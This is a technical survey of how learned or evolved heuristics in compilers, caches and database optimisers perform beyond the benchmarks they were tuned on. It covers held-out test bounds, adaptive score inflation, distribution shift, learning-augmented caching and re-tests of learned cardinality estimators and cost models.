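# How learned decision components in software perform outside the benchmarks they were tuned on

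## Learned decision components and how they are tested

Compilers, databases, caches and schedulers make many small choices as they run. For most of these choices, every option gives a correct result, and the options differ only in time, memory or size. A decision component is the piece of software that makes such a choice. Working out the best option usually takes far too long, so engineers write a heuristic, a quick rule that chooses well enough without finding the best option. A learned component replaces that hand-written rule with a model, formula or program produced by training or automated search. Its developers normally justify it by its score on a fixed collection of test cases, but users run other programs and need to know how closely its performance on those matches the score.

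Function inlining is a typical decision. When one function calls another, the compiler can leave the call in place or copy the body of the called function into the caller. Copying removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the code further. It can also make the program larger and take up more of the processor's instruction cache.

A cache keeps a limited number of objects in fast storage, and when it is full, it must evict one to make room for a new one. Many caches evict the object that has gone unused the longest. This works well until a program reads once through a very large file, and each object from the file replaces one the program will soon need again.

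In a database, the choice may be the order in which to join tables. A query that combines customers, orders and products returns the same answer whichever two tables the database joins first, but joining one pair first may produce an intermediate result of a few hundred rows, and joining another pair first may produce many millions.

### What takes the place of the heuristic

LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, the C and C++ compiler, has an inlining heuristic that engineers tuned by hand for years. It estimates the cost of the called function after inlining, allowing for instructions that would simplify away, and compares the result with a threshold. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaces this heuristic with a neural network that takes 11 numbers about the call, such as how many constant arguments it passes, and returns yes or no on whether to inline it. The code that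 preserves the program's meaning is unchanged, so a poor network makes the program larger without making it incorrect.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same decision with a selection loop. A language model writes candidate heuristics in C++, an evaluator runs each one on the test cases and scores it, and the loop keeps the best. The resulting heuristic has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's own, but it optimizes only for size, while LLVM's also optimizes for speed.

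Evolved formulas are an older approach. An evolutionary search builds an arithmetic expression from measured properties of the program, and the compiler evaluates that expression whenever it has to make a decision. *Meta Optimization* (2003), by Stephenson, Amarasinghe and colleagues, is an early and unusually well-documented example.

An engineer can read a learned component that is a formula or a page of C++, but cannot usefully read a neural network. For performance on new programs, this difference probably matters less than the fact that developers kept all three kinds of component because they scored well on particular programs.

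### From new inputs to live use

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of programs, queries, traces or problem instances on which people score components. The training set is the part that the learning or search procedure gets to see. A held-out test uses cases that it did not see. The baseline is the existing method with which the learned component competes, usually the hand-written heuristic. Where running time is the measure, the score on a single case *x* is the speedup

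s(x) = T_baseline(x) / T_new(x)

and the suite score is an average of s(x) over the suite. A "gain of 9%" therefore means an average speedup of 1.09.

An average of this kind describes one mix of cases. If users run a different mix, with more database code and fewer audio decoders for example, there is a distribution shift. Their average can then differ greatly from the suite score, and may be lower, even though s(x) stays the same for every program.

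The mildest test uses new cases from the same source, as in Cavazos and Moss's *Inducing Heuristics To Decide Whether To Schedule* (2004). Their learned rule predicts whether reordering the instructions in a short block of Java code is worth the compiler's time. Each training example pairs a block's features (such as its length and its fractions of loads, calls and floating-point operations) with a label based on a simulator's estimate of whether reordering helps. Using seven programs from SPECjvm98, a standard Java suite, they trained on six and tested on the seventh, repeating this so that each program served once as the test. The rule kept 93% of the benefit of reordering everything with 38% of the effort. But all seven programs came from one suite, and Cavazos and Moss trained afresh for a second group of programs, using only programs from that group, so neither experiment tests a rule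 on a different collection from the one it was trained on.

In *Automatic Tuning of Inlining Heuristics*, Cavazos and O'Boyle (2005) used a genetic algorithm to set the few numerical thresholds in a Java compiler's inlining rule. Their abstract reports a 17% reduction in total execution time on SPECjvm98, the suite they tuned on, and 37% on DaCapo, which they did not use for tuning, though their introduction attributes the 37% to SPECjvm98. If the abstract is right, the gain was more than twice as large outside the tuning suite. This seems at odds with the view of Trofin and colleagues, who rejected threshold tuning because, in their experience, values that suit one target do not carry over well to another. They trained three versions of their own network on a search application of more than 28,000 modules, then tested on three other Google applications, Clang and the SPEC 2006 suite. The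 network shrank the code there too, by varying amounts, and the three versions ranked in the same order on most of the new software as on the search application. So a score may be a fair guide to which of two candidates is better but a poor guide to how much either will gain on other software.

The surrounding software also changes. Four months later, Trofin and colleagues repeated their test with newer versions of both the applications and the compiler, and the gains were somewhat smaller but remained. Chen and colleagues measured their C++ heuristic on four monthly snapshots of the application they had evolved it on and found size reductions between 5.75% and 5.95%. Changing a compiler setting can apparently affect a component more than four months of ordinary development. In *Evolving Compiler Heuristics to Manage Communication and Contention*, Taylor, Coons and colleagues (2010) evolved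 small networks that place instructions on the grid of an experimental processor. A network trained at one optimisation level of the compiler was not effective at another, even on the same programs.

Live use is the hardest test because nobody selects the cases and because drawbacks that a benchmark suite's score leaves out also matter, such as extra compile time and individual programs that get worse while the average improves.

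These tests are ordered by how much may differ from training, from least to most, but the gain does not necessarily fall with each later test. On more than ten production binaries, most of them unrelated to the application used in the search, Chen and colleagues' heuristic reduced size by 8.79% on average. This was more than it saved on the application itself, and close to the 8.52% reduction from the neural network Google was already using.

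### Evolving a priority function

Stephenson and colleagues noticed that many compiler heuristics each depend on a single formula, which they call a priority function. The function scores each available option, and the compiler works through the options in order of score. Changing the function can greatly affect the compiled program's speed but cannot break the program, because the surrounding algorithm still allows only legal choices.

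Their main case is hyperblock formation. Some processors can avoid guessing which way a branch will go: they execute the instructions on both sides and throw away the results from the wrong side. A compiler for such a processor merges several paths through the code into one block, a hyperblock. Merging avoids the penalty for a wrong guess, but every merged instruction takes up machine resources whether or not its result counts, so the compiler has to pick which paths to merge. Trimaran, the research compiler in the study, ranked the paths by

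priority = exec_ratio × h × (2.1 − d_ratio − o_ratio)

Here exec_ratio is the probability that the program takes the path, taken from a profile, which is a record of an earlier run. The factor h is 0.25 if the path contains a hazard, such as a pointer dereference, that hinders other optimisations, and 1 otherwise. The two remaining terms are the length of the path's longest chain of dependent instructions and its total number of instructions, each divided by the largest value among the competing paths. A path that runs 60% of the time, has no hazard and has a value of one half for both ratios gets 0.6 × 1 × 1.1 = 0.66. A single pointer dereference would cut that to 0.165. The constants appear to come from trial and error, which is how compiler writers commonly choose such numbers.

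Genetic programming searches for a better formula by loosely imitating breeding. Stephenson and colleagues started with Trimaran's original heuristic and 399 other expressions, which the system built at random from arithmetic and logical operators, constants and measured features of the paths. The compiler used each expression to compile training programs, and a simulator ran the results. An expression's fitness was its average speedup over the original heuristic. To choose each parent, the system drew seven expressions at random and took the fittest. It then swapped a random part of one parent with a random part of another, and altered about 5% of the offspring at random. The system always kept the best expression, and it preferred the shorter of two equally fit ones.

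Compiling and running programs is slow, so each generation used only some of the training programs, with more effort on those doing badly against the baseline. The search ran for 50 generations and took roughly a day per training program on 15 to 20 machines. The paper's text gives the number of expressions replaced in each generation as 22% of the population, but its table of settings lists 22 expressions. The winner was therefore the best of about 4,800 candidates by the first figure, or about 1,500 by the second.

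The study used 24 programs, twelve for training and twelve held out for testing. The best general-purpose function gained 44% on the training programs with the input data used in the search, and 25% on the same programs with new input data. It gained 9% on the test programs, though Trimaran's original function was slightly better on three of them.

The fall from 44% to 25% happened with the source code unchanged. Stephenson and colleagues attribute it to the new data sending the programs along paths that the training data rarely or never exercised. Hyperblock formation is especially sensitive to this because the formula relies on profile data. Training on many programs at once seems to have helped a little. Functions evolved for one program at a time averaged 54% on the training data and 23% on new data, although those averages cover nine programs rather than the same twelve.

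It is also unclear why the winning formula works. Like Trimaran's formula, it marks down pointer dereferences, but it also slightly marks down the paths that run most often, which is the opposite of what an engineer would try. Part of the formula has no effect. Stephenson and colleagues say the reason it works is hard to know in such a complicated system. Without that reason, the test results are almost the only basis for predicting which new programs will benefit.

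### Register allocation and data prefetching

They repeated the exercise on two more optimisations. Register allocation decides which variables stay in the processor's few fast registers and which go to memory. Data prefetching loads data from memory before the program needs it.

| Average gain over the baseline | Training programs, training inputs | Training programs, new inputs | Unseen programs |
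|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperblock formation | 44% | 25% | 9% |
| Register allocation | 3% | 3% | 2–3% |
| Data prefetching | 31% | 36% | 1% |

For register allocation, nearly all of the small gain carried over to unseen programs. The gain on those programs is 3% in the text but 2% in the chart, and Taylor and colleagues also quote 2%. The learned function did worse than the baseline on two of the ten unseen programs.

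Prefetching had the opposite result, and here the cause is known. The existing compiler prefetched far too often for the ten floating-point programs in the training set, which came from the 1992 and 1995 editions of the SPEC suite, so the search found a function that rarely prefetched. Turning prefetching off would have come within 7% of the performance of functions evolved for single programs. New inputs did not hurt performance, because avoiding prefetching suited those programs whatever data they read. But when Stephenson and colleagues tried the function on the SPEC 2000 floating-point programs, a couple of which benefit from aggressive prefetching, the average gain dropped to 1%. A held-out test that varied only the inputs would not have revealed that the function was specific to the two older suites, since it scored higher on new inputs than in training.

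### Reading the gap between 25% and 9%

The hyperblock experiments ran in a simulator that gives identical timings on every run, so measurement noise cannot explain the gap. For this compiler and machine model, the score on the training programs greatly overstated the gain on new programs, even when the training programs were given different inputs. Still, nine of twelve unseen programs ran faster than with a human-designed heuristic.

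Some of the 16-point gap must come from differences in kind between the training and test programs, and not from overfitting, where the search fits accidents of its training programs. Stephenson and colleagues do think that some of their solutions overfit, but they did not divide the programs at random. They trained mostly on small media programs because those compile and run quickly, and eight of the twelve training programs are the two halves of four encoder–decoder pairs. The test group includes a C compiler, a Lisp interpreter and an object-oriented database. We can't tell from a single split how much of the gap comes from this difference.

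The twelve test programs may also have had less room for improvement. Nobody evolved specialised functions for them, so the best achievable gain is unknown. A 9% gain would be almost complete transfer if the best achievable were 10%, but less than a quarter of the possible improvement if it were 40%.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In the single-program searches, the first generation of random expressions often included one that beat Trimaran's function, which suggests that the function was not hard to beat. Taylor and colleagues compared their networks with a hand-tuned heuristic that was within 5% of what a slow search for good placements could find. Their specialised networks gained 12%, but their general one gained only 1.0% on its 47 training programs and 0.5% on a separate test set. They suggest that these gains may be small because the baseline was stronger, or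 because instruction placement matters less than hyperblock formation.

The 9% also comes from one of the less demanding kinds of test. The test programs were new, but many came from the same suites as the training programs, and the compiler and simulated processor stayed the same. The study came closest to testing a change of suite in the prefetching experiment, where the figure fell from 36% to 1%.

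Stephenson and colleagues warned that compiler developers who train only on the benchmarks others will use to judge their compiler may make it less general than it was before. In his later doctoral thesis, Stephenson addressed the choice of training programs with a scheme he calls collaborative compilation, in which ordinary users train the compiler's heuristics just by running their own applications.

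## Theory: what a held-out score guarantees

Stephenson and colleagues' evolved hyperblock function sped up nine of the twelve programs held out of its search. If those twelve were a random sample of the programs people compile, nine in twelve would estimate the share that benefit, and statistical theory would bound the error. The bound is looser when developers also use the test cases to choose the component. It applies only to cases from the same source as the test cases, however many are tested.

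### One finished component

Suppose the component is finished before anyone picks the test cases. Each case gives a score between 0 and 1, and the N cases are independent draws from a single source. The measured score is the average over these N cases, and the true score is the average over everything the source could supply. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the two differ by more than a margin t:

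P(|measured − true| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable risk of being wrong, and solving for t gives a margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|measured − true| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With 100 cases and a 5% risk, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and the margin is 0.14. A measured score of 0.80 then implies a true score between 0.66 and 0.94. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

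With twelve cases the margin is 0.39. Nine programs out of twelve is a score of 0.75, so the true share of programs that benefit could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. For an average speedup, the margin has to be multiplied by the width of the range of possible speedups. If a program can run anywhere from half as fast to twice as fast, that width is 1.5 and the margin for twelve programs is 0.59, much larger than a gain of 9%. Hoeffding's inequality covers the case where scores are as spread out as the range allows, so the margin is wider than necessary when most speedups lie close together. Other inequalities use the measured spread and can give smaller margins.

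The assumption of independent draws is harder to meet. An encoder and its decoder share much of their code, so a developer learns less from testing both than from testing two unrelated programs. People also assemble benchmark suites by judgement and convenience rather than random sampling, so the formula applies to a published suite only by analogy.

### The best of many candidates

Developers usually compare several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. This biases the winning score upwards, because candidates win partly by luck. If 1,000 candidates each have a true score of 0.5, the best score among them on 100 pass-or-fail cases will typically be about 0.66.

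To allow for this, the margin has to hold for all the candidates at once. Suppose there are k of them, all written before anyone draws the test cases. If each has a probability of at most δ/k of straying outside the margin, the probability that any of them does so is at most δ. This argument is called a union bound, and it replaces δ with δ/k in the formula:

|measured − true| ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2N))

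For 1,000 candidates and 100 cases, the margin is 0.23. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would raise it only to 0.30.

A selection loop proposes each candidate based on the results of the earlier ones, so the list of candidates is not fixed in advance. An appendix to *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) extends the argument to this case. Suppose the evaluator returns one bit per round, indicating whether the new candidate beat the current best. There are then two possible second candidates, one for each value of the first bit, four possible third candidates, and so on. After k rounds the loop can have reached any of 2^k outcomes.

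An actual run follows a single path through this tree. But once the search procedure and its random choices are settled, so is the candidate at every branching point, before anyone draws the test cases. The union bound therefore applies to the whole tree, which holds at most 2^(k+1) candidates:

measured − true ≤ √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2N))

After 100 rounds on 100 cases the margin is 0.60, which is almost useless on a scale from 0 to 1.

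| At a 5% risk of error | Margin with 100 cases | Cases needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One finished component | 0.14 | about 740 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates fixed in advance | 0.23 | about 2,120 |
| Selection loop, 100 rounds of one bit | 0.60 | about 14,600 |

Most loops return much more than one bit per round. Gallego's evaluator returned a speed for each of three test configurations, and he counts each speed as a 64-bit number, which makes 1,920 bits over ten rounds. A margin of a tenth of the score's range would then need about 67,000 test cases, compared with about 530 at one bit per round. The 1,920 bits are the most the feedback could carry, and a search may use very little of that, so 67,000 is probably far too cautious. Still, with only three configurations, the bound guarantees nothing under either count.

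If developers test the finished component once on 100 new cases, the margin goes back to 0.14 however long the search was, because the component was settled before anyone drew those cases. That margin no longer applies once someone changes the component in response to the result and tests it on the same cases again.

### How reuse inflates a score

When the margin is wide, this argument leaves open whether scores become inflated. The usual references on the problem are Dwork and colleagues' *The reusable holdout* and Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder*, both from 2015. Gallego credits this work with showing that optimising against a held-out set destroys its statistical guarantee, and with proposing mechanisms to restore it. He also constructs a search that inflates its score using only one-bit comparisons.

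In a made-up database example, developers test a component on 48 queries. Each query comes from one of twelve customers, who send equally many queries in real use, and the component can read the customer's identifier. The search submits a version that is fast for customer 1, slow for customer 2 and ordinary for the rest, and compares its score with that of a version that is ordinary for everyone. If the first version scores higher, customer 1 happens to have more of the 48 queries than customer 2. Five more comparisons show which customer has more queries in each of the other five pairs. The final version is fast for the customer with more test queries in each pair and slow for the other.

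In real use the gains and losses cancel, so the true score has not changed, but the score on the 48 test queries is higher. If a fast answer scores 1, an ordinary one 0.5 and a slow one 0, Gallego's simulation for a test of this size shows the score inflated by an average of 0.14 after only six comparisons. The minimum inflation he can prove is about 0.03.

In general, let the test cases fall into m equally likely groups, and let a candidate raise or lower its score on any group by σ. The expected inflation is then at least

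(σ/8) √(m/N)

after m/2 comparisons, so it grows in proportion to √(k/N), where k is the number of comparisons. The square root comes from chance differences between groups. Each group has about N/m cases, and two such groups typically differ by roughly √(N/m) cases. Adding these differences over m/2 pairs and dividing by N gives a quantity proportional to √(m/N).

Choosing the best of k fixed candidates can inflate a score only at the much slower rate √(ln k / N). The adaptive search inflates the score more because its last candidate combines the results of all the earlier comparisons, each of which revealed a small chance pattern in the sample.

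Gallego's proof requires at least four test cases per group, which limits the search to N/8 comparisons. The proof therefore does not show that a search can reach the 0.60 in the table.

It also assumes that candidates can distinguish individual test cases, or groups of cases, and behave differently on each. Gallego calls this richness. Whether it holds depends on what a component can read. MLGO's inlining network receives eleven numbers about a function call, which give it little information for distinguishing cases, while a program that can read table sizes, customer identifiers or configuration values can distinguish them easily. Gallego argues that programs tested under a set of run-time parameters meet the assumption by default, since they have to read the parameters to run.

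The search in the proof is also designed to exploit the test, and it compares candidates with a fixed reference, whereas an ordinary loop compares them with the current best. The result shows that one-bit feedback is enough to inflate a score, but not how often ordinary searches do something similar by accident. Gallego's audit of GPU programs addresses that question empirically.

He also proves a partial converse for candidates that single out test cases by specific values of the tested setting. If no value has a probability above μ and each candidate can single out at most L values, the expected inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). With 2,048 test cases, 64 comparisons and problem sizes spread evenly over about 100,000 values, the expected inflation is at most about 0.018σ. In simulation, it is about 0.14σ when the same number of cases falls into 128 recognisable groups.

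A wide spread of values gives little protection against a candidate that tests for ranges, such as "between 5,000 and 6,000". In another of Gallego's simulations, with 25,600 equally likely values, a search that grouped them into ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as one that used single values.

### When users run a different mix

All these margins shrink as N grows, but they measure the distance to the average over the source of the test cases. Users' cases may come from somewhere else. Let P(x) be the probability of case x in testing, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the component's score on it, again between 0 and 1. The true score in use differs from the true score in testing by

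Σ f(x) (Q(x) − P(x))

This sum is largest when f(x) is 1 on every case that is more common in use and 0 on every other case. Its size can therefore never exceed the total variation distance

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

which is the share of cases that would have to be swapped to turn one mix into the other. For a single finished component, adding this to the sampling margin gives

|measured − score in use| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)) + TV(P, Q)

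The shift term does not depend on N, so adding test cases does not reduce it. Suppose a suite consists of 50% audio decoders, 30% scientific code and 20% database code, while the mix at a company is 20%, 30% and 50%. If the programs within each kind are alike in both, the total variation distance is 0.30. The limit is 0.44 with 100 test cases and still just over 0.30 with a million.

The actual change may be smaller. If the component scores 0.9 on audio decoders and 0.4 on database code, its average falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The company can calculate this drop only if the developers published a score for each kind of program.

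A kind of program that never occurs in the test source adds its whole share of Q to the distance. If the two sources have nothing in common, the distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. You can't tell from the test scores how far apart the sources are, because the scores contain no information about Q. In data prefetching, for example, testing on hundreds more programs like those in the 1992 and 1995 SPEC suites would have measured the 36% gain there more precisely, but would not have better predicted the 1% gain on SPEC 2000.

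### Learning theory for algorithm selection

The union bound needs a finite list of candidates, but many heuristics contain a constant that can take any value. Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) show how to handle such families in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*. In their model, problem instances come from an unknown distribution, and each algorithm's performance on an instance is a number between 0 and H. The developer runs a set of algorithms on N independent instances and keeps the one with the best average. Gupta and Roughgarden ask how large N must be for every algorithm's average to be within ε of its expected performance on the distribution.

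The answer depends on the set's pseudo-dimension, d, which measures how freely its algorithms can fit individual instances. Pick some instances and give each one a threshold. If the set contains an algorithm for every possible pattern of results above and below the thresholds, it can fit those instances in any way at all, including ways that reflect only chance. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of instances for which this is possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm's average is accurate to within ε if

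N ≥ c (H/ε)² (d + ln(1/δ))

where c is a fixed constant. The winner's true performance is then within 2ε of the best in the set. For a finite set, d is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, much as in the union bound.

Gupta and Roughgarden's main finding is that the pseudo-dimension d is small for many common heuristics. One example is a greedy heuristic for the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items that fits into a limited space. The heuristic takes items in order of value / size^ρ, where ρ is a tunable constant. As ρ changes, any two items swap places in this order at most once. Among s instances with n items each, there are at most (sn)² pairs to compare, so the possible values of ρ divide into at most (sn)² + 1 intervals, and all values within an interval produce the same selections. A pseudo-dimension of s would require 2^s different behaviours on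 some set of s instances. With 100 items per instance, 2^s exceeds the maximum number of intervals once s reaches 23, so d is at most 22. With 1,000 items, it is at most 29.

Trimaran's priority formula for hyperblocks would roughly fit this pattern if an engineer tuned only its constant 2.1, because any two paths would also swap places at most once as that constant changed. Genetic programming can rearrange the whole formula, so there are far more candidates and the argument no longer gives such a small number.

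Arbitrarily close values of ρ can lead to completely different selections on the same instance. Testing a grid of values therefore does not by itself show that the values in between perform similarly, so the proof has to cover the whole infinite family.

*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of reasoning with a guarantee that applies whenever the parameter space divides into pieces on which performance is constant, linear or otherwise simple. The guarantee reproduces bounds that researchers had proved case by case for greedy algorithms, clustering and integer programming, and adds new ones for voting mechanisms and for dynamic programming in computational biology. The bounds are tight up to logarithmic factors in the worst case, so a better proof could not greatly reduce the number of instances needed in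 general.

These guarantees assume that future instances come from the same source as the tuning instances. Gupta and Roughgarden give the example of the US Federal Communications Commission's 2016 auction of television spectrum, which used a greedy heuristic that favoured stations with a high value and few conflicts with other stations. The designers chose the exact formula by trial and error on synthetic instances that they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theorem justifies this method after the fact, because tuning within a simple family of heuristics takes few instances. But the theorem covers only further synthetic instances of the same kind, and does not show how closely they resembled the real auction.

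Gupta and Roughgarden also consider instances that arrive one at a time and need not come from any fixed source. They show that, for natural families of algorithms, no learning method is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the best fixed choice in the worst case. Their positive results in this setting assume that the instances contain some randomness.

### Guarantees that hold for every input

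Work on learning-augmented algorithms makes no assumptions about the source. It accepts that the trained model's predictions may be wrong and designs the surrounding algorithm to limit the damage. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018), in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, introduce the idea with a search for a value in a sorted array. Binary search takes about 20 probes in an array of a million entries. If a model predicts the position, the program can look there first, then 2, 4, 8 and more places away until it has passed the target, and finish with a binary search between the last two places it checked. If the prediction is off by 8 places, the search takes about 6 probes after the first, and with the worst possible prediction it takes about 40.

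For problems where a program must decide without knowing what comes next, researchers measure the result by the competitive ratio. This is the algorithm's cost divided by OPT, the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field, define three properties in terms of this ratio:

- Consistency is the ratio the algorithm guarantees when its predictions are perfect.
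- Robustness is the ratio it guarantees whatever the predictions are.
- Smoothness describes how the guaranteed ratio grows with the prediction error, η.

An algorithm can be smooth without being robust, because a ratio that grows gently with the error may still grow without limit.

There is often a trade-off between consistency and robustness. The standard illustration is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and does not know how long the season will last. A computer deciding when to power down an idle component faces a similar problem. Without a forecast, the best deterministic rule guarantees a ratio of 2. With a forecast, the skier could buy on day 50 if it predicts a season of at least 100 days, and otherwise wait until day 200. A correct forecast then guarantees a ratio of 1.5, but a wrong one can raise it to 3. Other choices of the two days give ratios of 1 +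 λ and 1 + 1/λ, for any λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. In the limit of a large purchase price, no deterministic rule can improve on both ratios at once.

A caching policy is judged by its number of misses, which are requests for a page that is not in the cache. The best possible policy evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future, so the natural thing to predict is when each page will next be requested. A policy that trusts these predictions can miss far more often than the best policy even when the average error is small. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii describe a cache that holds two pages and a sequence that requests page a once, then alternates between b and c for 100 requests, then starts again. The model's average error is only one position per request, but it wrongly predicts that a will return almost immediately. The algorithm therefore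 keeps a and swaps b and c in and out, missing 100 times per cycle where the best policy misses twice.

Their solution, Predictive Marker, builds on an older algorithm called Marker. Marker marks each page when it is requested and, on a miss, evicts a random unmarked page. If a miss occurs when every page in the cache is marked, it clears the marks and starts a new phase. Predictive Marker instead uses predictions to choose which unmarked page to evict. If an evicted page is requested again within the phase, the algorithm has to evict another to make room, which can set off a chain of further misses. Once a chain becomes too long, the algorithm stops using predictions for it and evicts unmarked pages at random.

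Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, give its competitive ratio as

min{2 + 2√(4η/OPT + 1), 4H_k}

Here k is the number of pages the cache holds, H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and OPT is the number of misses under the best policy. η is the total error of the predicted request times, counted in positions in the sequence. For a cache of 100 pages, H_k is about 5.19. If η/OPT is 2, the bound is 8. If η/OPT is 30, the first expression gives 24, but the second caps the bound at about 20.7.

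The theorem in Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's original paper has different constants but the same cap. It gives a bound of about 14.6 when η/OPT = 2, and 2 instead of 4 when the predictions are perfect.

This guarantee caps the ratio for every sequence of requests, so it requires no randomly drawn test cases and has no shift term. That is an advantage over a held-out score for an operator who cannot foresee what users will request.

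But the guarantee does not mean that the cache will be faster than the one it replaces, because it compares the cache with a policy that knows the future, not with the existing heuristic. Marker uses no predictions and has a guaranteed ratio of 2H_k − 1, or about 9.4 for a cache of 100 pages. Going by the guarantees alone, predictions improve on that ratio only while η/OPT stays below about 3.1, and bad predictions can more than double the guaranteed ratio.

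Ordinary workloads are also far from the worst case. On memory traces from the SPEC CPU2006 suite, Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured average ratios of 1.48 for evicting the least recently used page and 1.39 for Marker. Their cache was divided into sets of 16 blocks, for which Marker's guarantee is about 5.8. An algorithm could meet a guarantee of that size and still miss several times as often as the simple rule it replaced.

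The error η is unknown until the requests have arrived. A developer can estimate it on held-out requests, but the estimate applies to future requests only if they come from the same source. Whether the predictions will be accurate enough to help therefore depends again on sampling and shift. The cap holds even if the source changes, but it only limits how bad the result can be.

Later designs have improved the guarantees. GUARD, which Chen and colleagues propose in the same caching paper, protects a page from eviction only after a request for a page it evicted earlier in the same phase, which signals that the prediction was wrong. It matches the best possible policy when predictions are perfect, and for 100 pages it caps the ratio at about 12.4. It adds only a small, constant amount of work per request, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this excludes the time needed to run the predictor.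 A cache with GUARD could therefore miss less often and still respond more slowly.

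## Re-tests of published components under common conditions

Papers that introduce a learned component usually compare it with a baseline on data, settings and hardware that their authors chose. A re-test runs several published components on the same machine with the same data and settings. Database researchers have re-tested learned components for each stage of query planning, mostly with less favourable results than the original papers reported.

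### From row counts to a query plan

A query in SQL, the standard database language, describes the result the user wants but not how to compute it. The query optimiser chooses a plan, which specifies the order in which to join the tables, whether to read each table in full or through an index, and which algorithm to use for each join. A query on four tables has 120 possible join orders, and the number grows quickly with more tables. The optimiser soon cannot try them all, so it has to predict which plan will be fastest.

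The optimiser predicts a plan's cost in two steps. It first estimates how many rows each part of the plan will produce, which is called cardinality estimation, and then uses a cost model to convert these row counts into a cost. In PostgreSQL, the open-source database used as the baseline in most of this research, the cost is a weighted sum of the disk pages a plan reads and the data it processes in memory. The optimiser picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

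Suppose a table lists a million films, of which one in ten is Japanese and one in a hundred is a samurai film. Traditional estimators generally assume that such conditions are independent, so they estimate 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1,000 Japanese samurai films. If nearly all samurai films are Japanese, the true number is close to 10,000. The optimiser must then join these films to a table of actors. It can look up each film's cast through an index, which takes 1 unit of work per film, or read the whole table of actors once, which takes 5,000 units. It chooses the lookups because it estimates that they will take 1,000 units, but they take about 10,000, twice as many as reading the table. The cost model's formula was correct, and only the row count was wrong. The next join also starts with ten times as many rows as estimated, so the error can grow from one join to the next.

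The usual measure of such an error is the q-error, the larger of the estimated and true values divided by the smaller. It is 10 in this example and 1 for a perfect estimate. A learned component can replace the cardinality estimator, the cost model or most of the optimiser.

### Cardinality estimators on fixed and changing data

By 2021 several groups had reported learned estimators that beat traditional ones, but their results were hard to compare because only one data set, from the film database IMDb, appeared in more than one of the papers. In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2021) tested five learned and nine traditional estimators on the same four tables and generated all the queries in the same way. The tables had between 49,000 and 11.6 million rows. Three of the learned estimators train on example queries with known row counts, while the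 other two, Naru and DeepDB, model the contents of the table.

The learned estimators were more accurate than traditional ones when the data did not change. For each table, Wang and colleagues compared the best learned and best traditional method on median error, 95th and 99th percentile error, and worst error. A learned method was more accurate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The gain on typical queries was small. On the largest table, the median q-error was 1.19 for PostgreSQL and 1.01 for Naru. The improvement was mainly in the rare large errors, and its size depended heavily on the baseline. On the same table, the best learned estimator's worst error was 1,758 times smaller than that of the best of three database systems, but only about 14 times smaller than that of counting matches in a random 1.5% of the rows. The sample takes up more memory than the statistics a database normally keeps,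 but it needs no training.

The test queries came from the same generator as the training queries, so this was a mild test. The database systems collected their statistics in seconds, while most of the learned estimators needed minutes or hours of training to reach their accuracy. Naru needed more than four hours on the largest table, even with a graphics processor. For a single method, changing the training settings could change the worst error by a factor of up to 100,000.

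To test changing data, Wang and colleagues added 20% more rows to each table and spread 10,000 queries evenly over the time until the next update. Queries that arrive before retraining finishes get estimates from the outdated model. With 100 minutes between updates and 75 minutes of retraining, that is three quarters of the queries. The most accurate estimator on fixed data can therefore do badly if it trains slowly. When updates came quickly, the learned estimators could not keep up and made large errors. They did better with less frequent updates, but none of them was consistently the best.

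### Better cost predictions without better plans

Heinrich, Luthra and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Learned Cost Models, Really?*, compared seven learned cost models with PostgreSQL's formula. On the IMDb data, all seven predicted running times more accurately than PostgreSQL by median q-error. They then used each model to choose join orders for JOB-light, a set of 70 queries on the same data. They generated every possible join order and took the one with the lowest predicted cost, so that a poor search method could not affect the result.

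Perfect choices would have given a total running time of 446 seconds. The choices made with the formula from PostgreSQL 10 took 518 seconds, compared with 530 for the best learned model, Zero-Shot, and 830 for the worst, QueryFormer. Zero-Shot was only about 2% slower than PostgreSQL 10, and it was faster than PostgreSQL 16, whose choices were 24.9% slower than the optimum, compared with 18.9% for Zero-Shot. Still, the more accurate predictions did not bring a comparable improvement in plans.

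A model with lower prediction error can still choose worse plans, because researchers usually measure accuracy on one plan per query, while an optimiser has to compare different plans for the same query. Suppose one plan takes 2 seconds and another takes 4. A model that predicts 3.1 and 2.9 seconds has q-errors of about 1.6 and 1.4, but it picks the slower plan. A model that predicts 20 and 40 seconds has a q-error of 10 on both and picks the faster one. One of the seven models, MSCN, uses the text of the query and a sample of rows from the tables but not the plan, so it predicts the same running time for every join order. On one query with 120 join orders, its median q-error was a fairly low 2.23, even though its predictions were no help in choosing between the orders.

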